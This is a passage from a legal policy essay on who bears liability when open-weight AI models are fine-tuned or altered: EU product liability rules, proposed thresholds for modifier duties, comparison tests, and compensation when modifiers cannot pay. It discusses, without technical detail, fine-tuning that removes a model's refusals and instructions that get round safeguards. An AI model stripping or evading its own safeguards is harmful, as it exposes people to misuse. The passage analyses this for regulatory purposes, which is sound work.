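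The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a dangerous adapter for free is therefore exempt, but a company that builds the adapter into a paid product is liable for the adapter's defects. The exemption is less certain for a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services, because the Directive also covers products that businesses give away. A commercial developer of a general-purpose model could therefore be strictly liable for defects while the maker of a dangerous narrow fine-tune is exempt, which is almost the opposite of the proposal.

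### Judging a change by its effects

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but combine it with "consequence scanning", a structured check of whom a modification might harm and how. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or the check revealed a major new risk. Because even a small fine-tune can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly, they considered requiring full tests for every one, but thought this would burden small businesses too much.

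Their test can cover changes that involve no training. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not make the modifier a provider, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might. Altering the weights to remove refusals would usually make the modifier a provider, however little computing it took.

Williams and colleagues compare three options for regulators: putting duties on modifiers, putting them on original developers, or relying on voluntary guidance and clearer tort law. Regulating modifiers would let authorities act directly against a dangerous change, but there are many modifiers, and some know too little about the base model to judge the risk. Regulating only original developers involves fewer companies, but they might ban useful modifications, and many of the possible rules, such as requiring developers to monitor customers, would be impractical for open weights.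 A company could also evade restrictions on its own training by setting up a subsidiary to do the prohibited fine-tuning.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and a requirement that original developers consider likely modifications. If these measures proved insufficient, modifiers of regulated models would have to register when they knowingly made a significant change to safeguards or had other reason to believe that the risk might be unacceptable. They would then have to show either that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it.

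The tests give different results for the same changes. The table assumes a regulated base model trained with 10²⁵ operations.

| Change | One-third threshold | Hacker and Holweg | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training out refusals with 10²⁰ operations | No new duties | Duties, because the risk rises | Duties, because the modifier knowingly altered safeguards |
| Tuning for hospital letters, which accidentally weakens refusals | No new duties | Duties if a check reveals a major risk | Duties if the hospital has reason to suspect an unacceptable risk |
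| Training in contract translation with 4 × 10²⁴ operations | Duties | Duties, unless strong evidence shows there is no need | Possible duties, because heavy computing is a warning sign |
| Writing instructions for committing fraud, with no training | No new duties | Duties if the instructions create a major risk | Probable duties if the instructions get round safeguards |

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, objects that the law treats fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model, even though it changes the model's capabilities and risks. Zhang would assign liability according to who controls those capabilities. Modifiers would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, be separately responsible for their data, and have to disclose risks and keep records. They would be judged by what they should have foreseen about expanded capabilities, not just by what they did foresee.

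That would help a victim of the hospital's letter-writing model, whose makers did not know they had weakened its refusals. But calling a change a "reconfiguration" can overstate what the modifier contributed. The term fits the removal of refusals, but OpenAI's researchers barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability by fine-tuning it. The maker of a "hacker" fine-tune that adds nothing should not be responsible for all of the base model's skill.

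Hacker and Holweg would divide liability by running the same tests on the original and modified models. If only the modified model produced the harmful output, the modifier would be liable. If the original produced it too, the original developer would be liable. The developer and modifier could share liability if both had contributed to the harm. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary archive of original models to make these comparisons easier. They also want a new law that would let courts presume a developer was at fault if it had not deposited its model, unless the developer proved otherwise.

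The comparison is useful, but it can give the wrong answer when a modifier removes refusals. With gpt-oss, for example, a court relying on it would blame the modifier alone for dangerous answers about biology, although most of the knowledge came from OpenAI's training. The court could correct this by also testing a copy of the original with only its refusals removed. If that copy performed as well as the modified model, the modifier had removed a safeguard but added no skill. Hacker and Holweg accept that an original developer may be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration, so their approach leaves room for this third test.

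Courts have less need for a numerical threshold than regulators do. Modifiers need to know before they start whether they must register or write a report, and a numerical threshold makes that easy to work out. A court hears the case after somebody has been hurt, when experts can measure what the modification did. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill on strict liability is also based on results, since it covers a model's capability "whether through initial design or subsequent fine-tuning". That wording helps determine which models the bill covers, but not whether the developer or the modifier should pay.

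### When the modifier cannot pay

Suppose the attack on the clinic switches off a ventilator and injures a patient. Her losses are $1.2 million in medical bills and lost earnings, and $800,000 for pain and suffering. A jury finds the thief 60% responsible, the security firm 30%, and the original developer 10% because it released the model carelessly. The thief has disappeared and the firm is bankrupt.

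American states differ in how they divide such losses. In some, each defendant pays only its own share, so the patient receives $200,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $2 million from any defendant, so the developer could pay ten times its share. California uses joint liability for financial losses but not for pain and suffering, so the developer could pay $1.28 million there (all of the $1.2 million in financial losses and 10% of the $800,000 for pain and suffering).

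In each case, the developer pays only because the jury found it careless. If it had taken reasonable care, the patient could not recover from it in negligence, even if the thief and the firm had no money. A modifier's insolvency can therefore increase what the developer pays only if the developer is already liable. An anonymous modifier has much the same effect, since the patient cannot collect from somebody she cannot find.

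The EU's Directive works similarly. A victim can claim in full from either the maker of the finished product or the maker of a component, but the component maker is liable only if the component itself is defective. A distributor can be liable if it fails to identify a manufacturer or another responsible business in the EU. An online platform faces the same risk only if an average consumer would think the product came from the platform or from a trader under its control. A website hosting free adapters under their uploaders' names would probably not be liable.

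There is a serious argument for making the original developer pay whenever the modifier can't. A hobbyist with no savings has little to fear from a lawsuit, whereas the developer has money and can reduce the danger in every derivative at once. Hacker and Holweg similarly argue that, in regulation, it is cheaper for one company to act on the original model than for a thousand to act separately on modified versions.

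This argument works only for precautions that the developer can take. Filtering may keep knowledge of biological threats out of a model, but no known filter would stop a stranger from training an image model on photographs of his former girlfriend. If the developer had to pay for that harm when the stranger couldn't, its liability would depend on the stranger's finances rather than on anything it had done wrong. It might respond by not publishing weights at all. A licence requiring modifiers to cover the developer's losses wouldn't help if the modifier was bankrupt.

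The better rule is to hold the original developer liable only for its own carelessness. A developer that publishes weights knows that some modifiers will be anonymous, penniless and indifferent to the law, and its precautions should account for them. If an affordable safeguard would have survived their modifications and prevented the harm, the developer should be liable for leaving it out, and there is a good case for joint liability when nobody else can compensate the victim.

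Some victims would still receive no compensation, because the developer was careful and the modifier has no money. The Directive's recitals suggest that governments could use publicly or privately funded compensation schemes in such cases. A levy on large AI developers could pay for one without treating them as wrongdoers. But a levy that charged careful and careless developers the same would give them no reason to take more care, so it could only supplement negligence claims, not replace them.
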